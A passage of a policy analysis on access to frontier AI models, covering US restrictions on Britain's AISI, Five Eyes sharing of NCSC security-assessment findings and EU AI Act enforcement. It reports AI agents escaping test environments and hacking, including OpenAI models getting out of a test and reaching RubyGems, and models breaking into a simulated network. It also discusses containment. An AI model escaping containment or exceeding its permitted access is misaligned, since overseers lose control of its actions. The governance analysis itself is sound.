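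On 1 December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had each broken into a simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models ran with their safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Disabling them probably required OpenAI's help. The article does not say whether AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

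The table separates what the US government did formally from what its officials asked for.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Legal force | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump invites developers to give the US government up to 30 days' early access | Voluntary | The White House, which published the text |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Compulsory until 30 June | Anthropic and Lutnick |
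| June | White House offices ask OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 | None | OpenAI, though only an unnamed source named the offices |
| Reported 24 September | National Cyber Director's office asks OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US tests are complete | None | Unnamed American and British officials |
| Reported 11 October | White House drops the September request | None | The Telegraph; Narayan confirmed only that AISI was testing the latest models |

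The only binding measure was not aimed at Britain, and Lutnick withdrew it two months before Mythos 5.1 appeared. According to the public record, the companies were free to refuse the September request.

They had good reason not to. The directive had deprived Anthropic of the use of its best models for 18 days, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the regulatory environment ad hoc. The company was also in a long dispute with the Pentagon and had filed confidentially to go public. RUSI observed in June that the US government can order developers to provide what they now offer voluntarily. An informal US request may be almost as effective as an order, and it leaves Britain with no published decision to challenge.

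### Should American agencies go first?

The official's phrase about American companies is a claim based on ownership, which doesn't by itself explain why an ally should wait. The security argument explains this better. The administration wanted time to protect American systems before developers shared new models with partners, an aim Mint describes more fully. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps attackers as much as defenders, so American agencies want to find and repair the flaws in their own systems before others get the same tool. The June order fits this aim because it also required officials to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities.

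That is a reasonable argument for delaying a general release, but a weaker one for keeping a model from AISI, because giving a few British testers access under confidentiality terms does not make the model available to criminals. American systems would be at greater risk only if AISI leaked the model or its findings, if British intelligence used the model against the United States, or if a test went wrong. AISI's incident in August shows that the last risk is real, but the official quoted by Politico didn't mention it, and American developers had similar incidents.

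The British government replied that "these risks do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone. De Zoete stressed AISI's "trusted relationships" with developers and pointed out that it had tested GPT-6 Astra. Britain appealed to a shared interest and did not claim any right to the models.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and argued that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. By November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If American testing has to come first and CAISI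 does it, AISI must wait for an agency with less money and capacity. But this comparison leaves out the NSA, which has far more expertise in hacking than CAISI and is responsible under the June order for deciding which models need early review.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy institute, thinks the arrangement cannot last. He called the Mythos 5.1 report "just the start of what is to come" and said any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years is "unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

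Access came back within weeks, which counts partly against McBride's view. But it came back through lobbying, and a later administration or quarrel could end it again. The quarrel need not be about AI. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get models earlier if it regulated online speech less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri are more optimistic than McBride about AISI's future, but they also conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted. They want it to do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as research on how to verify what AI systems are doing.

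Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing compulsory. Britain would need new legislation for that. A legal duty would help if a company were reluctant to allow testing, but much less if its home government were. For example, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a British law that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have reached it. And if the US government issued another directive like the one of 12 June, the developer would have to break American law, break British law or leave the British market.

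The United States may make testing compulsory before Britain does. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, has raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*. American agencies would then have a legal right to access models, while AISI would still have to request access.

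### A home state's veto over a security assessment

The access assessors need depends on what they are trying to find out. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, explains that someone checking whether an AI system discriminates unlawfully may need only its inputs and outputs. For harder questions, NTIA relayed a suggestion to copy the New York Federal Reserve's practice of placing a team inside every major bank in the city. A security assessment is closer to the bank example because much of the work has to be done inside the company.

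Washington would have more reason to object to a British assessment of an American developer's security than to early British testing of a model. A developer usually intends to release its model sooner or later, so the advantage AISI gains from early access shrinks every week. But a list of the developer's unrepaired weaknesses could help whoever holds it steal the current model and perhaps the next one. If the US government was unwilling to let an ally test Mythos 5.1 for a few weeks, it would presumably want strong assurances before letting the same ally learn how to break into Anthropic.

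Not all of the American argument for limiting British model testing applies to inspections of a developer's security. A British inspection of a developer's network would not give anyone a new tool for attacking American hospitals or banks, so their systems would not need to be secured first. A good assessment by an ally would also serve the June order's aim of protecting American intellectual property.

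Such an assessment would find plenty of weaknesses if Geoffrey Irving is right. Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian in October that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. This was his informed judgement, not the result of an inspection. AISI's December test adds to the worry, since Peter Haigh of NCSC expects models with similar hacking skills to be available for anyone to download during 2027. But the simulated network had no security team watching it, so the test doesn't show that such a model could defeat a developer's defences.

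Delay also matters less for security assessments than for model testing. A thirty-day delay can use up all the time AISI has to test a model before release, but a company's login system and guards can still be assessed a month later. Interruption is the greater danger, because if the US government withdrew its consent halfway through an assessment, British assessors would hold a partial list of weaknesses and the developer might not get the explanations it needed to repair them.

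Anthropic received the June directive at 5:21 in the afternoon and announced the shutdown the same day. A similar directive could just as suddenly stop a British team's work in California, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as an export. Using a dummy file would reduce the risk, though the team might still need to read controlled code.

A directive that barred foreign employees from a model could also weaken the developer's own security, because some of those employees might help protect the model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

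A developer that did not want a British security assessment could also use its home state's veto as an excuse, and Britain would struggle to check whether Washington had really objected. Outsiders still do not know whether Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI because officials asked it to or for its own reasons. British officials could guard against this by asking the US government for its position in writing before approaching the company. They could offer the protections that the June order requires when American agencies receive a model, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

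The US government may prefer to leave security assessments to private auditors. On 3 December the White House announced that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year under a voluntary accord with the administration. The auditors will monitor "model safety", and the planned controls are meant to stop models from unexpectedly getting into other people's systems, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The announcement did not include the separate task of protecting the models from theft. If the companies later add that to the auditors' work, Washington could argue that no foreign agency needs to inspect the companies, and Britain would have to decide whether to trust a report by auditors they had chosen and paid.

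## Five Eyes intelligence sharing and a developer's consent

A developer that lets NCSC test its network has to consider who else might see the results. NCSC is part of GCHQ, which shares most of its intelligence with the NSA and with the equivalent agencies of Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A developer that consents to a British assessment might therefore end up revealing the weaknesses in its defences to several governments. The published rules do not make clear whether this would happen, but they show what a developer should ask for before it signs.

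### What the UKUSA agreement covers

Britain and the United States made their agreement on communications intelligence in 1946 and later named it UKUSA. They extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the NSA. The most detailed public text, published in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (2010), is a revision that NSA and GCHQ representatives had agreed informally by October 1956. It commits the two sides to exchange intercepted messages, decryptions, translations and analysis "continuously, currently, and without request". Either side needs the other's agreement to exclude any of this material, but it can withhold methods and techniques by notifying the other and describing what it is holding back.

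These duties apply to foreign communications, and the agreement does not count the United States or any Commonwealth country as foreign. A list of weaknesses that NCSC compiled with a company's permission is also not an intercepted message. As worded, then, the agreement does not require NCSC to tell the NSA about the defences of a developer in London or California. A French developer is less protected, because France is foreign under the agreement and the exchange includes information about foreign communications equipment and procedures. Even so, the agreement is about agencies collecting intelligence, and an assessment done with a company's consent is a service to that company.

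Cooperation has grown well beyond the 1956 text. *International Partnerships* (2023), a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, found that the partnership now covers every form of intelligence collection and assessment, and that members share by default unless security or a national sensitivity prevents it. Britain can still withhold information, and the five countries often work in smaller groups. A promise to keep information about a developer's weaknesses within Britain would therefore be compatible with membership.

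### How a weakness could travel from NCSC to the NSA

Suppose NCSC tests an American developer and finds a forgotten copy of its weights on a badly configured backup server. The testers got in through a flaw in the server's remote-access software that the software's maker doesn't know about. The backup server is a problem for one company, but the flaw affects everyone who uses the software.

| Route to the NSA | What the public record documents | What is only possible |
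|---|---|---|
| Shared reporting | GCHQ and the NSA exchange intelligence reports by default | NCSC describes the backup server in a report that the NSA receives |
| Liaison staff | Liaison officers have wide access to units that produce communications intelligence, under the 1956 text | An American officer in Britain reads the assessment file |
| Vulnerability handling | Allies give each other software flaws | NCSC passes on a flaw it found during a consented test |

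An assessment could reach other Five Eyes agencies through shared reporting only if GCHQ treated it as intelligence. The NCSC has its own international partnerships, as the Intelligence and Security Committee noted, and sometimes deals with a different agency from GCHQ's usual partner in the same country. It could keep assessment reports out of the intelligence system. It could also send the NSA a general warning about a method of attack without mentioning the developer.

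Liaison staff are a less likely route. The 1956 text excludes them from areas that hold information the host agency cannot exchange, and a team testing a company's network does not produce communications intelligence. Some British sites have since become more integrated. For example, British military intelligence designed its centre at RAF Wyton to have staff from the other four countries working on the same floor. No similar arrangement is publicly known for NCSC's testing teams.

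The evidence of sharing is strongest for vulnerabilities. When Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE, decides what to do about a flaw, it considers whether an ally supplied the flaw and had already assessed it under a similar process. This suggests that allies do pass flaws to one another. It is not known whether any of those flaws came from a test that a company had agreed to.

British law would permit all of these routes. *Appendix 2 to Judgement of 23 July 2018* (2018), from the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, summarises the relevant statutes. Under section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, GCHQ may use information obtained for one of its functions for any other, so it could use something learned through its defensive work for spying. GCHQ may also disclose information for the proper discharge of its functions without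 breaching a duty of confidence. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 requires the disclosure to be necessary, but GCHQ itself decides in the first instance whether it is.

Choosing a different assessor would not remove the risk, because section 19 also protects anyone who gives information to an intelligence service for use in its functions. AISI or a private testing firm could therefore give GCHQ the list of weaknesses despite having promised the developer confidentiality, although the section does not require them to.

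Agencies could share the results of capability testing through the same channels with less harm to the developer, because the results don't reveal how to enter its network.

### What the two equities processes leave out

Both governments have published procedures for deciding whether to report a newly found flaw to the product's maker or keep it secret for spying. IPCO, which oversees the British agencies' use of surveillance powers, describes the British procedure in *The Equities Process*. GCHQ keeps a flaw secret only if doing so has "a clear and overriding national security benefit". A technical panel considers the flaw first. More difficult cases go to a board whose chair usually comes from NCSC, and then to a committee under NCSC's chief executive, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from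 global community* reported that the agencies review each decision within twelve months.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, Ian Levy, then NCSC's technical director, described disclosing flaws as the default and said there had to be "a very good reason" not to. One reason he gave was that disclosure could sometimes make a product's users less safe. In 2019, NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw that let an attacker take complete control of some older Windows computers. But the security researcher Weaver (2019) pointed out in *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process* that outsiders could not tell whether GCHQ had disclosed the flaw immediately or used it first and reported it once an adversary had found it.

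The US government's charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), applies to flaws newly discovered and not publicly known. It favours disclosure unless the government has an overriding interest in using the flaw. Several departments take part, but the NSA provides the secretariat. In Britain, NCSC's chief executive has the final say in most cases. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* took this as a sign that Britain gives more weight to defence. The article also criticised both processes for lacking realistic independent oversight. Britain has since partly addressed this by putting the commissioner's oversight on a statutory basis in December 2022.

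The backup server would probably fall outside both processes. The American charter excludes devices that are merely misconfigured, and the British process covers flaws in technology, not one company's mistakes. No published procedure would therefore require either government to weigh the developer's safety against the value of a way into its network. NCSC would normally tell a developer what its test had found, but its duty to do so would come from their agreement.

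The software flaw would enter the British process, and GCHQ could decide to keep it secret. The developer might then invite testers in, give them all the access they asked for and never learn about one of the routes they had used. Other users of the software would also remain exposed.

Sharing the flaw with an ally could also mean that the ally never reviews it for disclosure. SecurityWeek reported that the British and American processes each exempt flaws shared by the other country. If that reading is right, NCSC could give the flaw to the NSA and no American panel would consider whether to tell the software's maker. Canada's rule seems less strict, since CSE treats an ally's earlier assessment as only one of the points it considers.

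Agreements with companies create another gap, because the American charter allows for contracts that restrict what the government may disclose. In Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, called this exception "problematic" because such contracts are reportedly common in this field. His main concern was firms that sell flaws to governments, but a cautious AI developer could cause the same problem by making its assessors promise to keep their findings secret. It would do better to let them report flaws in software it has bought to the software's maker, without naming the network where they found them.

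### Originator control and NOFORN

Intelligence agencies limit onward disclosure through what the Intelligence and Security Committee calls the control principle. An agency that shares information still owns it, and the recipient may not reveal the information, or even that it received it, without the owner's permission. American agencies mark some documents ORCON, short for "originator controlled", which requires recipients to ask before passing them on. In principle, if NCSC gave the NSA the developer's list, NCSC could stop the NSA from sending it to Canada.

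In this system, though, the agency owns the list, not the developer whose weaknesses are on it. NCSC could approve a request from Canada without asking the developer. The developer gains some control only if NCSC promises not to approve such requests without the developer's consent.

NOFORN, another American marking, means that a document may not go to foreign governments or nationals. It would stop the NSA from giving GCHQ an American assessment of Anthropic, for example, but it would not stop a British assessment from going to Washington. NCSC would need to use the British marking UK EYES ONLY to prevent that. Officials choose these markings and can change them, and a company cannot insist on one unless its agreement with them gives it that right.

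Agencies observe the control principle mainly because they want to go on receiving intelligence. In 2010, for example, the English Court of Appeal strained intelligence sharing with the United States by requiring publication of American intelligence about the mistreatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had detained. An ally can punish a breach by sharing less in future, while a developer can refuse the next assessment only if it finds out about the breach.

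Secrecy makes that unlikely. British agencies also follow a "third party rule", under which they don't pass one partner's material to another. Details of this rule are rarely public, but campaigners obtained some through a lawsuit that released a 1961 security agreement between Britain and the United States. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* describes the rule as an obstacle to oversight. If the NSA misused the developer's list, the officials who knew might be unable to tell the developer.

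### What the courts have required

The main court cases on Five Eyes sharing concern private messages. In *Liberty v GCHQ*, civil liberties groups complained that GCHQ was receiving communications that the NSA had collected in bulk or from American internet companies. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in February 2015 that the arrangements had broken human rights law because the public could not know the rules that governed them. It held that they had since become lawful because the government had disclosed enough about those rules during the case.

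The European Court of Human Rights considered similar complaints in *Big Brother Watch v the United Kingdom*. In May 2021 its Grand Chamber found that Britain's own bulk interception lacked adequate safeguards, partly because nobody independent of the government authorised it. But the judges found, by 12 votes to 5, that the rules for receiving intelligence from foreign agencies did not violate the right to privacy. They also held that a state may send bulk-intercepted material abroad only if its law makes clear when this is allowed and the state checks that the recipient can keep the material secure and limit further disclosure.

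A developer could use these rulings to argue that GCHQ needs clear, public rules before it sends assessment results to an ally. The argument would be strongest for personnel files, which affect individuals' privacy, and weaker for network diagrams. Neither court required an agency to obtain the consent of the people whose information it shared, so a developer that wants a right to refuse will have to negotiate one.

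### Why a firm might object: Belgacom and Apple

Belgacom, now Proximus, was Belgium's main telecommunications company, and the Belgian state owned most of it. In September 2013 Der Spiegel reported that GCHQ had broken into the company's network, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The attackers wanted to reach the routers that carried international mobile traffic. They reportedly identified engineers with privileged access and redirected their computers to fake copies of websites the engineers used, which installed spyware. GCHQ has never confirmed the operation. Belgian newspapers reported in 2018 that prosecutors had found evidence pointing to Britain but that the British authorities had refused to help them.

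Belgium was Britain's ally in NATO and the European Union, but it was not in the Five Eyes. A firm in a similar position would notice that the attackers' early work closely resembles the start of a security assessment. GCHQ reportedly had to find out for itself which engineers could reach the routers, whereas an assessor asks for a list of everyone with access to the weights. Mistral could reasonably fear that giving NCSC such a list would save a spy months of work, and French law might also restrict what it could hand over.

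The case is a weaker argument against British assessments in general. It predates NCSC, which opened in 2016 partly to give companies a more approachable body to deal with. It also shows that an agency can enter a network uninvited, so refusing an assessment does not protect a developer from GCHQ. An assessment might find weaknesses that GCHQ or another agency is already using.

The Apple dispute involved an American firm and two governments inside the alliance. In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Britain's Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to give the authorities a way to read encrypted cloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which forbids recipients to reveal that they have received one. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users and brought a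 legal challenge.

Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, called the reported order a serious violation of Americans' privacy. She wrote that neither Britain nor Apple had told her about it before the press reported it. In August 2025 she announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order, limited to British users' data. Apple had not restored the encryption option in Britain by the end of 2025. The Home Office does not confirm or deny such orders, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether one is still in force.

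By Gabbard's account, Britain had not told the United States, its closest ally, about its order to Apple, one of the largest American companies. The order would have weakened Apple's security and was not part of an assessment, but the dispute shows that sharing by default has limits. A British promise to withhold information from Washington is therefore believable. However, Britain can also give a company secret orders that affect its security, and an American developer might wonder whether a detailed map of its network would help officials write one.

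### Drafting and enforcing a consent form

The American developer in the earlier example could ask NCSC to sign a consent form before testing begins. The form would need at least six terms, and the developer could enforce some of them much more fully than others.

The form would name everyone allowed to read the full results. The developer can enforce much of this without going to court by keeping the results on its own computers and recording who opens them, though it cannot stop readers from remembering what they saw. The form should expressly exclude other British agencies. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the agencies have a policy to "acquire once and use many times" for large sets of personal data, and they might treat an assessment the same way.

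NCSC would promise not to share anything with another agency or state without the developer's written consent, and to mark its notes UK EYES ONLY. The developer would want this term most, but it would be one of the hardest to enforce. If GCHQ told the NSA about the backup server for the proper discharge of its functions, section 19 would probably defeat a claim for breach of confidence. The developer might argue that the disclosure was unnecessary, or that a public body should keep a formal promise, but both arguments look untested in this setting. The developer would also have no contract with the NSA.

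Under a weaker existing rule, an organisation that receives a large set of personal data from a British agency may not pass it on without agreement in advance or approval through a procedure called "Action-on". The form could adopt this rule and also require the developer's approval. Even then, naming "the NSA" as a recipient might be too broad, because the NSA's director also leads the military's Cyber Command.

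NCSC would delete its notes once the developer had repaired the weaknesses, or after a fixed period such as 90 days. The developer could not search GCHQ's archives to confirm the deletion, and NCSC could not delete copies that allies already held. Data-protection law gives some support for personnel records, since even the intelligence agencies must not keep personal data longer than necessary, but it does not protect technical details such as a description of a backup server. Letting NCSC take very little information away would be more reliable than a promise to delete it.

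NCSC would report every weakness to the developer within a few days, including any that GCHQ wanted to keep secret, and would not use them for spying. The promise about use may be stronger in law than the one about disclosure. Section 19 allows GCHQ to reuse information across its functions, but its wording on broken promises mentions only disclosure, so a contractual ban on use might survive. A court could read the statute differently.

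The bigger difficulty is that a developer cannot complain about a flaw it never heard of. It could reduce this risk by having its own engineers or a private firm work alongside NCSC and record everything the testers do. It could also ask for the surveillance commissioner to examine any decision to keep secret a flaw found during the test. Technology companies have made a milder request in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, which proposes a time limit and continuing review for any decision to keep a flaw secret. GCHQ can wait up to twelve months before reviewing such a decision, which would be a long time to leave a route to the weights open.

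The testing team would include no staff seconded from another agency or country unless the developer had agreed. This is the easiest term to enforce, because the developer can check names at the door and refuse accounts to anyone else. But the developer cannot see who works alongside the testers in their own offices, so the form should cover everyone with access to the file, including managers and technical specialists who never visit the developer.

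If a law or an order required NCSC to disclose the results, the agency would warn the developer first, where it legally could. That exception is unavoidable, but it leaves a large gap. Apple reportedly told members of Congress that British law would bar it from telling them about an order if it had received one. Similarly, a US order might forbid an American developer to continue with the test. The consent form should at least allow the developer to stop the test and cut off the testers' access at any time, which it can do without a court order.

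If the developer sued, it would probably have to bring any human rights claim against GCHQ in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can hear evidence in secret and often doesn't tell a losing claimant whether the agency did anything. Ordinary courts can hear contract claims against the government, but they too can consider sensitive evidence without the claimant present. The Official Secrets Act 1989 deters leaks to some extent by making it an offence for an intelligence officer to disclose information without authority, but the offence doesn't cover disclosures that GCHQ authorised.

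A developer should therefore rely most on the terms it can enforce itself, such as control over entry, accounts and copies. The written promises about disclosure and use still have some value, because if the NCSC broke them and the breach became known, other developers would be less willing to let it in.

### The case for sharing the findings

A developer might also want its findings to reach the NSA. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2019* (2019) attributes part of the centre's effectiveness to being in GCHQ, which lets it combine national security capabilities with technical knowledge. GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee that international partnerships gave it technical capability "far beyond what the UK could afford alone". An assessor with access to allied reporting is more likely to know which foreign agency is interested in a developer and how that agency usually breaks in.

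Much of this benefit does not require the NSA to see the developer's weaknesses. The NSA can tell NCSC how a hostile agency operates, and NCSC can use that information to design its test without sending back anything about the developer. However, NCSC does have to share some of what it learns with the NSA. If NCSC found the same mistake at two developers and told the NSA, the NSA could warn others in the United States. Removing the two companies' names might not protect them, because there are so few frontier developers that an experienced reader could guess which ones NCSC had tested.

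Sharing could also spare a developer repeated tests. The Five Eyes countries already rely on each other's analysis and divide some intelligence work to avoid duplication. If the NSA trusted a British test of a developer's London office, it would have less reason to demand its own. A developer that refused all sharing might face two break-in tests, leaving both governments with lists of its weaknesses anyway.

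How much this matters depends on the company. An American developer already has to deal with the US government, and could reasonably name the NSA as a recipient in return for one test instead of two. It would still want to keep the list from the other three members. The same would apply to Google DeepMind, because its weights are probably stored largely on American servers. Mistral has less to gain from avoiding an NSA test, since the NSA has no authority to demand one, and a leaked list would expose it to a foreign state where several of its largest competitors are based. It could still accept information about attackers from the NCSC, but it would have good reason to have a French agency do the testing.

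## The European Commission's security demands on American developers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lets the EU demand information about a developer's security without first negotiating a consent form. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, on the EU market. The company can be based anywhere, according to guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's AI Office in Brussels enforces the rules for these models, and companies have risked fines for breaking them since 2 August 2026.

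So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions, but some of them concern the theft of models. Those questions are closer to a security assessment than anything in the agreements that Britain and the United States have announced with Google.

### What developers have to protect

Article 55 of the Act covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises. The Act doesn't define "adequate" or use RAND's levels.

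A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies some of the detail and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Signatories to its Safety and Security chapter commit to protecting a model from theft and unauthorised access throughout its life. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the measures include multi-factor authentication and limits on sharing accounts and devices. The chapter also covers insider threats and physical security. Each signatory names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects, so a company has some discretion over whether to defend against state hackers.

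Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has to show its compliance another way.

### How far an evaluation may reach

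Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises it.

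*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission, when evaluating a model, to ask for access to its source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while using it. Its evaluators may receive every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The developer has to meet the Commission's deadline and remove any technical obstacle that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

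These powers cover some parts of a security assessment much better than others.

| Part of a security assessment | What the EU's rules provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Power to demand records and further information | The developer selects and explains the evidence |
| Interviews | The Commission reserves the right to interview staff | The regulation on evaluations has no rules for interviews |
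| Network design | Access to code, weights and hosting infrastructure | Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation |
| Break-in test | Accounts with an employee's level of access | No stated permission to go beyond what those accounts allow |
| Staff and premises | Written questions about physical protection | No mention of visits to offices or data centres |

The claim about interviews comes from an Associated Press report, WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

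If the Commission wanted to check a developer's cybersecurity under Article 55, it would have a good argument for examining the servers that hold the weights. The developer could reply that Article 92 is about evaluating models and allows wider access only to support capability testing. The powers are too new for a court to have settled this.

Evaluators given accounts with an employee's access could see what a disloyal researcher could do with ordinary permissions. The EU regulation doesn't clearly authorise them to try to get past those permissions, so the Commission would need the developer's agreement for that test, as a British team would. A bigger gap in the Commission's powers is that it could not send inspectors into a data centre in Virginia without American consent, even though Article 55 obliges developers to protect their data centres.

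One clause in the regulation could weaken a developer's security. The Commission can require the developer to disable logging of the Commission's access, so that the company can't learn what the evaluators are looking for. This is sensible in capability testing, since a company might otherwise adjust its model. But defenders use logs to detect intruders, and anyone who stole the password to an unlogged account with an employee's permissions could use it without being recorded. The clause applies only as far as the evaluation requires, so a security assessor could leave the logs on.

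Article 78, which governs confidentiality, allows authorities to request only the data they strictly need and requires them to protect it and delete it once they no longer need it. These are legal duties, whereas a developer that admitted Britain's NCSC would have to negotiate similar promises. However, the article also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement, and it doesn't require the developer's consent.

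### The questions of August and November

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers days later. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

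According to Nemko Digital's account of a report by the news site Euractiv, the AI Office asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by other AI systems. The office also asked what access outside evaluators get, what companies do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how companies monitor models after release.

The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, but it did not name them (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models had received the security questions and about 20 companies had received questions on copyright (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). In an interview published on 9 October, she named OpenAI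 and Anthropic among the recipients and said that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

On the same day, she told the Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. In Dublin on 14 October, she warned that companies were spending too little time and money on testing, according to Krone's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit*, which lists Google among the companies questioned.

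Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), who summarized the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* without verifying it independently, wrote that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. "Investigating" probably overstates the legal position, because in November Virkkunen still described a formal investigation as something that could follow the requests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

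On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had since changed their practices. Virkkunen said that all the companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies, but she complained that the office lacked a full picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. The questions were still prominent in enforcement news on 24 November, when Uuk (2026) reviewed developments in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

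The November questions concern containment, which means keeping a model inside its test environment. Some containment barriers also make weights harder to steal, but a developer could contain its models well and still lose the weights to a spy with an employee's password. The August questions about theft are therefore more relevant to a security assessment. The Commission has not published the answers, and written answers cannot show whether the defences would withstand an attack.

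### Does the Act apply to models still in testing?

The incidents happened while the developers were testing their agents, and it is unclear whether the Act applies at that stage. Its definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this limit may not help the Commission, because an agent that escapes from a simulation was never meant to be in the real world.

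The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave a narrower version to the news agency AFP. He said that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack. Four members of the European Parliament disagree. One of them is Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

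Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. The wording of the exemptions seems to favour the critics when a developer never releases the model. If the developer does release it, the Commission can more easily argue that the duty to control risks also covered the months of training and testing.

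The answer affects what companies must report. In May, OpenAI models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a report the Act required. If the exemption covers such tests, OpenAI may have had nothing to report.

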